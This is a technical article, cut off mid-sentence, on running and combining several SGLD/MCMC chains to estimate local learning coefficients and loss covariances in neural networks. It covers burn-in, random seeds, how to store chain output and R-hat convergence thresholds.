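# Combining several MCMC chains when measuring neural network loss landscapes

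## Background: sampling around a trained network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The loss landscape is the graph of the loss over all possible settings of the weights. It is a surface above a space with one dimension per weight, so billions of dimensions for a large language model. Training stops at one point on this surface. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how they do it, measure the shape of the surface around that point, because it can differ greatly between two networks with the same loss. They do this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample from a probability distribution using a random walk. Each walk is called a chain, and researchers usually run several and then have to combine them into one result.

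### Flat directions and the local learning coefficient

Here w* denotes the trained weights and L(w) the loss at some other setting w. In the textbook case, the loss rises like a parabola in every direction from the best setting, and the parabola's curvature is all one needs to know. Neural networks do not fit this description. In many of them, one can double the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out without changing what the network computes, so the loss stays level along that path. Directions in which the loss is flat, or rises more slowly than a parabola, are called degenerate. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a small example with two weights u and v and the loss (u + v)², where raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

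Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models of this kind. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted its central quantity to a single trained network. Their local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the room for harmless change shrinks as the definition of "harmless" gets stricter. Choose a tolerance δ, and let V(δ) be the volume of weight settings near w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than δ. For small δ,

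V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (−log δ)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, m is a positive whole number (when m is 1, the logarithm drops out), and the exponent λ is the LLC.

If a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below δ as long as w lies between −√δ and √δ. This interval has length 2δ^(1/2), so the LLC, which is the exponent of δ, is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2δ^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. At a tolerance of δ = 0.0001, the first weight can move by 0.01 and the second by 0.1. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes 0. When the loss is a sum of such terms, one for each weight, the exponents add, so a sum of d squared weights has an LLC of d/2. The loss (u + v)² has an LLC of only 1/2, although it has two weights. A lower LLC therefore means that the weights can move in more ways without raising the loss much, and in that sense the network is simpler.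 Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC, λ, as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved.

Nobody can compute V(δ) directly for a real network. Aoyagi has derived exact coefficients for deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear step between layers, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact coefficient for any polynomial in two variables. A transformer has many more variables and a more complicated loss. The matrix of second derivatives at w* cannot determine the coefficient either, because a quartic direction and a completely flat one both have zero curvature there but contribute differently to the coefficient. Researchers therefore use sampling instead.

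### The local posterior and how SGLD samples it

The idea is to scatter weight settings around w*, more thickly where the loss is low, and to record the loss at each. Ji, Wang and Sun compare this to dropping marbles near the bottom of a valley and noting how high each comes to rest. Lau and colleagues scatter the settings according to a probability distribution known as the local posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ · Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

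Lₙ is the average loss over n training examples. The product nβ, the inverse temperature, determines how strongly a high loss lowers a setting's probability. The localisation strength γ penalises distance from w*. Lau and colleagues take β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. Later work often uses far smaller values. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) sets nβ to 50 for one model and 1,385 for another, with γ at 0.5 and 1. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 and 300. Because nβ and γ are part of the definition of the distribution, chains with different values of either measure different quantities, and averaging cannot reconcile their results.

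The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at w* and repeats one update:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) · [ nβ · ∇Lₘ(wₜ) + γ · (wₜ − w*) ] + √ε · ηₜ

Lₘ is the loss on a minibatch, a small random batch of m examples; ε is the step size; and ηₜ is Gaussian noise, generated anew at each step, with one number for each weight. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the second term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them from settling. A step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, which makes the method feasible for large models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the same update to a reward model (a network that scores answers) with nine billion parameters. Each weight setting the researcher keeps is called a draw.

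The LLC estimate is then a single line of arithmetic:

LLC estimate = nβ · ( average of Lₙ over the draws − Lₙ(w*) )

The one-weight example, without the tether, shows how to get an exponent from an average loss. With the loss w², the local posterior is the bell curve exp(−nβ·w²), whose variance is 1/(2nβ). The average loss equals this variance, so multiplying it by nβ gives an estimate of 1/2. With the loss w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4. In both cases, multiplying by nβ cancels the inverse temperature and leaves the exponent.

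The tether makes the cancellation incomplete. In Ji and colleagues' formula for quadratic losses, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ). This is close to 1/2 when nβμ is much larger than γ, but only 1/4 when the two are equal, which is the same value a quartic direction gives. Loosening the tether reduces this error but can let the draws move too far from w*. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that standard localisation let the draws move each weight by several times its own magnitude, far enough to change the model's predictions. When they made the tether strong enough to prevent this, the sampler drew only from the Gaussian around w*.

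Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, and its estimates closely tracked Aoyagi's exact values across the whole range of sizes. This evidence supports the estimator, but it comes from the only realistic family of networks whose true values were known. For their image model, a ResNet18, they had no true value to calibrate against and relied on comparisons between similar networks. The estimator also assumes that w* is a local minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works through a loss that is a plain slope with no curvature. The draws move down the slope, their average loss falls below the loss at the starting point, and the formula returns a negative number. A checkpoint from the middle of training can easily have the same problem.

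### Covariances over the same draws

The same draws also give estimates of the covariance between observables. An observable is any number computed from the weights, such as the loss on one example. If two observables have a positive covariance, then when one is high in a draw, the other tends to be high too. Two uses of these covariances are most common in the literature.

The first is training data attribution, which asks which training examples are responsible for a given behaviour. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, answer it with the local Bayesian influence function (BIF). For a training example i with loss ℓᵢ and an observable φ,

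BIF(i, φ) = −Cov( ℓᵢ(w), φ(w) )

where the covariance runs over the local posterior. The formula comes from a derivative. Give example i an adjustable importance bᵢ, so that the posterior contains the factor exp(−bᵢ·ℓᵢ(w)), and ask how the average of φ responds as bᵢ grows. Differentiating that factor yields minus the average of the product φ·ℓᵢ. Differentiating the normalising constant adds back the product of the two separate averages. The sum of the two is minus the covariance, so one can predict the effect of re-weighting an example without re-weighting anything. If φ is the loss on some query, a negative BIF means that more weight on example i would lower that loss.

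Kreer and colleagues tested the predictions by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The BIF did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the older influence functions, which require inverting the matrix of second derivatives. On Pythia-14M, a small language model that had been fine-tuned, the BIF did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling there. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the same covariance to detect anomalies.

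The second use looks for structure inside the network. Suppose the data distribution depends on a number h: a fraction h of the text is computer code, say, and the rest is the ordinary training mixture. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility of an observable φ as the rate at which its average responds to h, divided by nβ, and show that

χ = −Cov( φ(w), ΔL(w) )

where ΔL is the loss on code minus the loss on the ordinary mixture. (The BIF is the special case in which the change in the data is extra weight on a single example.) For φ they take the rise in loss when only one component of the network moves, for instance one attention head, with all other weights frozen. Every component therefore needs chains of its own.

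They applied this to a transformer with two layers, sixteen attention heads and three million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for individual tokens, 20,000 from each dataset, and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table. The second pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text, from the other heads. This separation matched earlier work that had identified the circuit's heads in the same model, and the match held in all four training runs they examined. The second pattern accounted for only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. An interpretability result can depend on a small part of the covariance matrix, so even small errors in the matrix can matter.

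Susceptibilities also guide changes to the training data. *Patterning* (2026) uses them to find the tokens that most strongly engage the induction circuit, then re-weights those tokens in training to change how the circuit forms. Hitchcock and colleagues studied a transformer that models percolation, the formation of connected paths across a random grid. Their susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids are easier to learn from, and models they retrained on data biased towards such grids did learn faster. The loss term in the local posterior matters for this kind of work because it helps susceptibilities distinguish between components. When *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) removed that term by setting nβ to zero, leaving only an isotropic Gaussian around w*, the susceptibilities of different components became extremely highly correlated with one another.

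The LLC depends on the difference between the average loss over the draws and a fixed reference, the loss at w*. A covariance depends on how far each draw is from a mean that must be estimated from the same draws. Each chain has its own mean, so the choice of merging rule can distort a covariance more than it can distort the LLC.

### Correlated draws and the case for several chains

One SGLD step moves the weights only slightly, so each draw resembles the one before it. This matters both at the start of a chain and throughout the rest of it.

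The chain starts at w*, where the loss is at or near its lowest. The loss climbs, then levels off and fluctuates randomly. Draws from the climb lower the average loss and therefore the LLC estimate, so researchers discard them as burn-in. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of every chain in their main experiments. They advise running the chain until the trace, the sequence of loss values along it, is flat, since even a slow upward slope can indicate significant underestimation. In the percolation experiments, Hitchcock and colleagues ran each chain for 10,240 steps and kept only the last 512, or 5%.

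After burn-in the draws are still correlated. Let ρₖ be the correlation between values of an observable k draws apart in a settled chain. The autocorrelation time is

τ = 1 + 2 · (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

and the effective sample size (ESS) of N draws is N/τ. The ESS is the number of independent draws that would fix the mean as precisely. If τ is 50, a thousand draws are worth twenty, and the standard error of the mean is about seven times what one would calculate by treating the draws as independent.

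If we ignore minibatch noise, we can calculate τ for a quadratic direction from the SGLD update. Each step multiplies the distance from w* by a = 1 − (ε/2)(nβμ + γ) and adds fresh noise, so ρₖ = aᵏ and τ = (1 + a)/(1 − a). Baker and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 and γ = 300, which give a = 0.85 and τ of about 12 in a direction where the loss is flat. If every step supplies a draw, their 200 draws are equivalent to about 16 independent draws in that direction. Lau and colleagues used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1 on ResNet18, which give τ of about twenty million steps in a flat direction, but their chains had at most 3,000 steps. Correlation decays much faster along steep directions, because the curvature adds to the pull toward w*. Each observable therefore has its own autocorrelation time, and the trace of the average loss can look settled while the weights are still spreading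 out along directions that barely affect it.

One reason to run several chains is speed. The chains are independent, so they can run in parallel on separate processors, and draws from different chains do not share random steps. However, the total number of steps is higher because each chain needs its own burn-in. Hitchcock and colleagues ran twelve chains for the percolation model, using 122,880 steps in all to obtain 6,144 draws. One long chain with the same burn-in would have produced as many draws in 15,872 steps, but it would have taken about one and a half times as long as the twelve chains run in parallel, and its draws would have formed one correlated sequence. Baker and colleagues, who ran four chains, regard averaging over them as only a partial remedy for correlation.

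The other reason is that a second chain can expose a failure that does not show in the first. A chain that has stayed in one part of the local posterior has a flat trace and a respectable ESS, because both reflect only the places it visited. If another chain levels off at a different loss, at least one of them does not represent the whole distribution. Hitchcock and colleagues inspect the traces and reject sampler settings on this ground, and statisticians make the same comparison numerically with R-hat. Agreement between chains does not prove that they represent the whole distribution, because they can all share the same error. SGLD has no guarantee of convergence in these landscapes, and with a constant step size it is likely to be biased, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out.

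When the chains have finished, the researcher has a table with an entry for every chain, draw and observable. Twelve chains of 512 draws, with losses recorded on a thousand examples at each draw, produce more than six million entries. The researcher must then reduce this table to a reliable estimate of one LLC or one covariance matrix, with a meaningful error bar.

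## Setting up the chains and saving their output

Most of the decisions that matter come before the first SGLD step, because a researcher can redo the calculations on a saved table of losses at any time but cannot repair the sampling that produced it. If two chains ran on the same random numbers, or if the file no longer records which chain each draw came from, the statistics may look fine but mean little.

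### How many chains, and how long

The total number of draws varies more than thirtyfold across published settings. Kreer and colleagues ran fifteen long chains for an image classifier but four short ones for their retraining tests. Baker and colleagues ran four chains throughout and halved their length for per-token susceptibilities. Hitchcock and colleagues used more chains and discarded most of each one for both the percolation model and a second transformer, which predicts how colliding particles move.

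| Experiment | Chains | Burn-in steps | Draws per chain | Total draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreer and colleagues, Inception-v1 on ImageNet | 15 | 10 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Same, Pythia-2.8B on the Pile | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Same, Pythia models of several sizes | 4 | 0 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Same, ResNet-9 retraining on CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Same, Pythia-14M fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 4 | 150 | 300 | 1,200 |
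| Baker and colleagues, susceptibilities | 4 | none listed | 200 | 800 |
| Same, per-token susceptibilities | 4 | none listed | 100 | 400 |
| Hitchcock and colleagues, percolation | 12 | 9,728 | 512 | 6,144 |
| Same, colliding particles | 16 | 1,800 | 200 | 3,200 |

The Wikipedia run may have kept either 300 or 150 draws per chain, because Kreer and colleagues describe T in two ways. In their main text, T is the number of draws collected after burn-in, but in their appendix it is the length of the chain, and burn-in discards the first draws.

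For a fixed total number of steps, running more chains makes each one shorter but makes it easier to judge how much they disagree. If each chain yields its own estimate, the spread of those estimates gives an error bar without requiring the autocorrelation time. For roughly normal estimates from C chains, the relative error in the spread itself is 1/√(2(C − 1)), which is about 41% with four chains and 18% with sixteen. A 95% interval therefore has to extend 3.2 standard errors either side of the mean with four chains and 2.1 with sixteen.

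A chain cannot reveal a correlation that lasts longer than the chain itself, and adding more chains that are also too short does not help. It therefore makes sense to choose the chain length first, based on the slowest observable of interest, and then use the remaining compute to run more chains. Hitchcock and colleagues partly followed this approach by lengthening the chains and enlarging the minibatches whenever no combination of step size, nβ and γ gave stable traces.

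### The starting point and the burn-in

Statisticians usually prefer to start chains at widely scattered points. If the chains then arrive at the same averages, their starting points no longer affect the results, which is decent evidence that each chain has explored the distribution. In work on neural networks, however, the chains usually all start at the trained weights, w*. Kreer and colleagues' pseudocode records the losses before the first step, so without burn-in the first draw of every chain is the trained network itself. The chains therefore agree automatically at first, and their agreement remains partly automatic until the noise has moved them apart.

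There is a good reason to start at w* all the same. The local posterior describes the neighbourhood of one trained network, and a chain that starts far away may settle in some other neighbourhood. The obvious way to scatter the starts is to draw them from the localising Gaussian, which is what remains of the local posterior when one removes the loss. Each weight then has a standard deviation of 1/√γ, or about 0.058 at the γ of 300 that Baker and colleagues used. This looks harmless, but their model has three million weights, and squared distances add up over weights:

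distance from w* ≈ √(d/γ) = √(3,000,000/300) = 100

Here d is the number of weights. Practically every start lies within about 0.04 of this distance, and any two starts are about 141 apart. No start drawn from this Gaussian lands near w*.

A Gaussian start can raise the loss sharply because it moves the weights as far in steep directions as in flat ones. The distance alone would not be a problem. A settled chain has the same spread as the Gaussian in flat directions, so in a very degenerate landscape a chain that starts at w* also ends up far away, but it gets there along directions in which the loss hardly rises. In a quadratic direction with curvature μ, a Gaussian start raises the loss by μ/(2γ) on average, compared with μ/(2(nβμ + γ)) under the local posterior. With μ = 100, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, these are 0.167 and 0.015. The excess adds up over all the steep directions, and from a point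 with such high loss the gradient may well lead into a different valley.

A compromise is to start the main chains at w* and add a few test chains with a smaller displacement. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0058 per weight moves a model of three million weights by 10 units. If the test chains level off at the same loss as the main chains, the starting point probably does not matter within that distance. If they level off at a different loss, either the test chains have left the neighbourhood or the main chains have not explored it, and the researcher can investigate which. Chains that move only one component of the network are less of a problem, since a component with 30,000 weights starts only 10 units away even under the full Gaussian.

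We can use the SGLD update to estimate roughly how much burn-in a chain starting at w* needs. If we again ignore minibatch noise, the variance in a flat direction after t steps is a fraction 1 − a^(2t) of its final value, where a = 1 − εγ/2. For Baker and colleagues, a is 0.85, and the variance reaches 95% of its final value in about ten steps, a small part of a chain of 200 draws. For the ResNet-9 settings of Kreer and colleagues (a step size of 10⁻⁵ and γ = 10,000), a is 0.95 and the variance takes about thirty steps to reach that level, in chains that kept all 100 draws. For their Pythia models of several sizes, a is 0.99925, and the variance would have reached only 53% of its final value after 500 steps. These last two figures are for plain SGLD. Kreer and colleagues report better results with a preconditioner, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients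 and can make flat directions settle much sooner.

The same group swept over nβ and γ for the ResNet-9, with a burn-in of either 0 or 100 steps. With 100 steps, the estimates predicted retraining about equally well across the other settings, provided that the loss trace had levelled off. The safest policy is to save the burn-in along with everything else and decide where to cut after looking at the traces, because the early steps show how the loss rose before levelling off.

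### Random numbers and evaluation data

Two chains with the same start, noise and minibatches produce identical draws, so counting both doubles the apparent number of draws. This can happen by accident when a program resets the random seed at the start of each chain. Kreer and colleagues used the Python library devinterp. According to its release notes, reproduced on Safety's *Devinterp* page, version 1.3.0 corrected the seeding across chains, and older seeded runs are not reproducible. It takes a minute to check that the traces of any two chains differ after the first step.

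Sharing only the minibatches does subtler harm. The gradient noise then pushes all the chains the same way at the same time. Suppose that it supplies a fifth of the random motion, so that the means of any two chains have a correlation r of 0.2. The true variance of the overall mean exceeds the variance one would infer from the spread of C chains by the factor

(1 + (C − 1)·r) / (1 − r)

which for four chains is 1.6/0.8 = 2. The error bar is too small by a factor of 1.4, and R-hat cannot detect this, because the chains really are close together.

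Hitchcock and colleagues give each chain its own noise, its own sampler data and its own fixed evaluation set for measuring the observables, with 4,096 examples for percolation and 2,048 for the particles. Baker and colleagues instead measure the loss on random batches of 64, which takes less compute per draw but adds measurement noise to the trace. If the loss varies across examples with a standard deviation of 1, a batch of 64 gives each draw an error of 0.125. Averaging over 200 draws reduces the error to about 0.009. Multiplying by an nβ of 30 then gives an error of 0.27 in the LLC, which is usually tolerable.

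Fresh batches are riskier for covariances. When a researcher measures two observables on the same fresh batch of m examples, the batch's sampling noise affects both, which adds 1/m times their covariance across examples to the estimate. In the example just given, the variance of the loss would be too high by 1/64, or about 0.016. In the quadratic case, ignoring the tether, the true variance of the loss over the local posterior is λ/(nβ)², where λ is the LLC. At nβ = 30, the batch noise therefore adds about as much variance as the true variance for a network with an LLC of 14. Measuring the two observables on separate batches removes this bias from their covariance, but not the extra scatter.

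Fresh batches also make a chain seem to move faster than it does. If half the variance in a trace is batch noise, every autocorrelation falls by half, and a true autocorrelation time of 50 appears as 25.5.

With a fixed evaluation set, the peculiarities of the sample become a constant offset in the measured loss. This offset cancels in the LLC if one also measures the loss at w* on that set, and it cancels in a covariance computed within a single chain. The result still describes those particular examples, however many draws one takes. Giving each chain a different set, as Hitchcock and colleagues do, makes this error visible in the spread between chains. But the chains then have different offsets, so their mean losses can differ even when the sampling is perfect. To distinguish different offsets from poor sampling, one can save the weights of a few draws from each chain and measure their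 losses on a common set.

### Keeping the chain axis

The saved table of losses should keep a separate axis for chains. In their Wikipedia experiment, Kreer and colleagues start with an array that has axes for chains, draws, examples and tokens. They then stack the chains end to end, which they describe as treating all draws as belonging to a single chain. They justify this by noting, correctly, that duplicate draws are very unlikely. The main concern, however, is that the chains can be in different places, which can happen without any duplicate draws.

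Stacking the chains into one long chain is harmless if the original array is also kept. If only the stacked version remains, without a record of the order and the chain length, the usual diagnostics can't be computed. In an astronomy example, pysersic's *Fitting Multiple Sources in an Image*, ArviZ (a Python package for examining samples) receives an array of shape (1, 1000) and warns that it needs at least two chains and four draws.

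The pseudocode from Kreer and colleagues contains an error of this kind. For C chains of T draws, it stores the losses in a table with CT columns and puts draw t of chain c in column (c − 1)C + t. The index should be (c − 1)T + t. With four chains of 100 draws, the printed version writes the second chain to columns 5 to 104, over most of the first, and the fourth to columns 13 to 112. Only four draws remain from each of the first three chains, and columns 113 to 400 keep their initial zeros. A covariance over all 400 columns would then mostly reflect the contrast between real losses and zeros. For two examples with average losses of 2 and 3, this contrast contributes 0.28 × 0.72 × 2 × 3, or about 1.2. The final line also returns the covariance without the minus sign that the BIF requires. Both look like typesetting errors, since the array stacking described for the Wikipedia run uses no such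 index, but anyone who implements the method from the pseudocode will need to correct them.

The usual reason for saving less output is its size. In the Wikipedia run, 1,200 draws of the losses on 4,352 sequences of 1,024 tokens come to 5.3 billion numbers, or about 21 gigabytes at four bytes each. Averaging over the tokens of each sequence reduces this to 21 megabytes. Kreer and colleagues mention another option, updating a covariance matrix after every draw without storing the losses, but they point out that this saves memory only when there are more draws than data points. In this run, the full matrix would take 76 megabytes, more than the averaged losses it would replace.

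Even where a running total saves memory, keeping only one total for all chains discards the information needed to tell whether they disagree. Suppose two chains each record two draws of one observable. In one experiment, both chains give 1 and 3. In another, the first chain gives 1 and 1 and the second gives 3 and 3. Both experiments have a count of 4, a sum of 8 and a sum of squares of 20, so the totals are the same whether the chains agree or never overlap.

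The remedy is to keep separate totals for each chain: the number of draws n, the vector of means m, and a matrix M of summed products of deviations. For each new draw x, one updates them in this order:

n ← n + 1

δ ← x − m

m ← m + δ/n

M ← M + δ · (x − m)ᵀ

The covariance inside the chain is M/(n − 1). The totals for all chains together follow from the separate ones,

M_all = Σ M_c + Σ n_c · (m_c − m̄)(m_c − m̄)ᵀ

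where c runs over the chains and m̄ is the mean of all draws. The first sum contains the within-chain variation and the second the between-chain variation. One can always add them later, but nobody can split M_all once the separate totals have gone. Updating deviations in this way also avoids subtracting two large and nearly equal numbers, which is a real danger when losses near 3 vary only in the second decimal place. For the same reason the totals need more precision than the model. Kreer and colleagues ran their speed comparison in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 1/64 between 2 and 4.

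Per-chain totals take C times the memory of a single total and still lose the order of the draws. Keeping separate totals for each tenth of a chain preserves enough of the order to see drift and to move the burn-in cut. Measuring autocorrelation requires full traces, but only of a few quantities, such as the average loss, the distance from w* and the losses on some individual examples. Traces of ten such quantities over all 122,880 steps of the percolation chains would fit in five megabytes.

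### What devinterp returns

The research group Timaeus maintains devinterp, and its output format has changed. Under version 1, which Timaeus' *devinterp package* page documents, the LLC trace is an array with one row per chain and one column per draw. Version 2.0, from 2026, replaced that interface. According to PyPI's *DevInterp* page, the function `llc()` now returns the overall estimate (`llc_mean`), one estimate per chain (`llc_per_chain`) and a `loss_trace` with one row per chain and one column per step. The number of columns is

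draws × steps between draws + burn-in steps

so the burn-in is in the array, as are the steps between draws. With 200 draws five steps apart and a burn-in of 500, each row has 1,500 entries. Anyone who averages whole rows, as one could with a version 1 trace that had no burn-in, will include the climb from w*. The entries are also raw losses, not LLC values.

The library's `bif()` function handles covariances by sampling and returning a matrix of pairwise correlations in one call, but a single matrix does not show whether the chains agreed. `sample()` instead writes the loss on every token to disk, so the LLC, the BIF and any per-chain comparison can be computed later from the same draws. Susceptibilities require one such file per component, and labelling each file with its component is as important as keeping the chain axis inside it.

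## Measuring whether the chains agree

Two chains never give exactly the same average, because each contains a limited number of random draws. A test of agreement therefore has to check whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. The most widely used test is R-hat, which the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992. It compares the spread of the pooled draws from all the chains to the spread within individual chains.

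### From two variances to R-hat

Take one observable, such as the average loss, and suppose that C chains have each recorded it at T draws. Let m_c be the mean of chain c, s_c² the variance of its draws about that mean, and m̄ the mean of all the draws. The within-chain variance W is the average of the chains' own variances:

W = (1/C) · Σ s_c²

The between-chain variance B is the variance of the chain means, multiplied by T:

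B = T · Σ (m_c − m̄)² / (C − 1)

The factor T puts B on the same scale as W. If the draws were independent and had variance σ², the mean of T draws would have variance σ²/T, so B and W would both estimate σ². In a settled chain with autocorrelation time τ, the mean varies more, so B is close to τσ².

W by itself tends to underestimate σ², because it measures how far each draw lies from its own chain's mean and not from the true mean. The average squared distance from the true mean has two parts: the average squared distance from the chain's mean, and the squared distance between the chain's mean and the true one. The first part is W·(T − 1)/T, and B/T estimates the second. Their sum is

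V = W · (T − 1)/T + B/T

and R-hat is the ratio of the two estimates, expressed as a standard deviation:

R-hat = √(V/W)

When the chain means are close, B/T is much smaller than W and R-hat is close to 1. When the chains have different means, R-hat rises because V includes the gaps between them but W does not. In the earlier example of two chains that both record 1 and 3, W is 2, B is 0 and R-hat is 0.71, the lowest possible value for chains of two draws. If one chain records 1 twice and the other records 3 twice, W is 0 and R-hat is infinite.

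### Splitting, ranking and folding

The basic formula misses several kinds of failure. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend a version with three modifications.

The first is to cut each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, which exposes a drift that all the chains share. Suppose four long chains all climb steadily from an LLC of 18 to 22, with random scatter of 2 around the trend. Every chain has a mean of 20, so the ordinary R-hat is 1.00. The half-chains have means of 19 and 21, and split R-hat is about 1.12. Chains that start together at w* tend to climb together, so splitting matters more here than in most MCMC applications.

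Rank normalisation deals with extreme values. Take two chains of 1,000 draws with means of 20 and 24 and a standard deviation of 4, for which R-hat is 1.22. Now replace one draw in the first chain with a spike of 2,000, as might happen when the sampler briefly becomes unstable. The spike increases W more than a hundredfold, and R-hat drops to 1.00. To prevent this, one sorts the draws of all chains together and replaces each value by a normal score,

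z = Φ⁻¹( (r − 3/8) / (S − 1/4) )

where r is the draw's rank, S is the total number of draws and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. The spike is now merely the highest of 2,000 ranks, and R-hat returns to about 1.2. Vehtari and colleagues tested a harsher case, four chains from a distribution with infinite variance, one of them shifted by two units. The older R-hat stayed very close to 1, while the ranked version detected the shift.

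The LLC, however, is an average of the raw losses, so a spike of 2,000 raises its chain's estimate by about 2. Ranking keeps the spike from hiding a disagreement between chains but does not remove it from the estimate, so the largest draws are worth checking too.

Folding detects chains that have the same centre but different widths. It replaces each draw with its distance from the median of all the draws, then ranks these distances and computes split R-hat on them. Draws from a wider chain are farther from the median on average, so a difference in width becomes a difference in means. In another test by Vehtari and colleagues, one of four chains had only a third of the others' variance, and the older R-hat did not detect it. For normal draws, folding gives an R-hat of about 1.05 in this case, which fails a threshold of 1.01 but passes one of 1.1. A chain that is too narrow may still give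 a correct LLC, but its covariances will be too small. Vehtari and colleagues report the larger of the folded and unfolded R-hat values.

### Different formulas under the same name

Published R-hat values are not always on the same scale. The formula in common use differs slightly from Gelman and Rubin's original, as *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) points out. Vats and Knudson (2018), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, print both formulas and note that coda, an R package, still uses the original. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, change the weight on W slightly so that R-hat cannot fall below 1. These differences hardly matter for chains of a few hundred draws.

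Leaving out the square root matters more. *Hierarchical Bayesian CMB Component Separation with the No-U-Turn Sampler* (2019), a cosmology paper, defines R-hat as V/W and accepts values up to 1.1, which is √1.1, or about 1.049, on the usual scale. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, also leave out the root and add a correction for the number of chains. A value of 1.1 corresponds to about 1.04 on the usual scale with their three chains, and to no more than 1.049 with any number of chains. Anyone who borrows a threshold should therefore check which formula it was used with.

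### What a threshold means

For settled chains, R-hat is another way of expressing the effective sample size. The variance of one chain's mean is σ² divided by that chain's share of the ESS, so B/T is about σ²·C/ESS, while W is about σ². Substituting these into the formula gives the approximation that Vats and Knudson use:

R-hat ≈ √(1 + C/ESS)

Solving for the ESS gives C/(R-hat² − 1). The table lists this ESS for four chains, along with the standard error of the overall mean as a fraction of the observable's standard deviation.

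| R-hat | Effective draws per chain | Effective draws in all | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 1.1 | 4.8 | 19 | 0.23 |
| 1.05 | 9.8 | 39 | 0.16 |
| 1.01 | 50 | 199 | 0.07 |
| 1.001 | 500 | 1,999 | 0.02 |

The threshold varies widely in practice. Vats and Knudson looked at 100 randomly chosen 2017 papers that cited Gelman and Rubin, and found that 43 used a threshold of 1.1, 10 used a looser one and 12 used 1.01. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) calls 1.1 acceptable and 1.05 more stringent. *A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference* (2026) gives 1.1 as a common choice. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) sets the limit at 1.05, although none of its own values exceeded 1.002.

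Vats and Knudson consider an R-hat threshold of 1.1 much too high. In one of their examples, three chains of 75 draws reached an R-hat of 1.0053 while the estimated distribution was still far from the true one. They propose choosing the precision first and deriving the threshold from it. A 95% interval whose full width is a tenth of the observable's standard deviation requires 1,537 effective draws, which with three chains means an R-hat below 1.001.

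Vehtari and colleagues recommend an R-hat below 1.01, with at least four chains and an ESS above 400. They found that R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before the chains have converged, and that this happens much less often with a threshold of 1.01. The R-hat and ESS thresholds are consistent, because splitting four chains in half gives eight, and eight chains with an R-hat of 1.01 have about 400 effective draws.

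Work on the LLC has used looser thresholds. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) treat values below 1.1 or 1.2 as generally suitable. They cite Vats and Knudson among their references for this, although those two object to 1.1. With the eight chains Carroll and colleagues ran, 1.2 corresponds to about 18 effective draws and 1.1 to about 38.

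A loose R-hat threshold can be reasonable when the LLC is the only goal, provided the chains are exploring the same region and R-hat is high only because there are few draws. In the quadratic case, a draw's LLC value has a standard deviation of √λ, which is 10 for an LLC of 100. Eighteen effective draws then give a standard error of 2.4, or 2.4%, which is accurate enough for many comparisons. However, an R-hat of 1.2 could just as well come from chains that have settled in different places, in which case more draws would not help.

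R-hat is a noisy estimate because B is calculated from only C chain means. With four settled chains, B is less than a quarter of its expected value about one time in seven. Chains whose R-hat should be about 1.04 therefore pass a threshold of 1.01 about that often. Vats and Knudson saw the same instability in simulations with five strongly autocorrelated chains. When they stopped each run as soon as R-hat fell below their threshold, some runs stopped almost at once and others continued for more than 30,000 steps. They propose replacing B with an estimate that also uses the means of short batches within each chain. This makes the stopping times much more consistent and also makes it possible to calculate R-hat for a single chain.

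The ESS needs a similar precaution. If one computes it for each chain from that chain's own autocorrelations and adds up the results, four chains at four different levels can appear to supply hundreds of effective draws. Vehtari and colleagues instead combine the chains' autocorrelations at each lag k:

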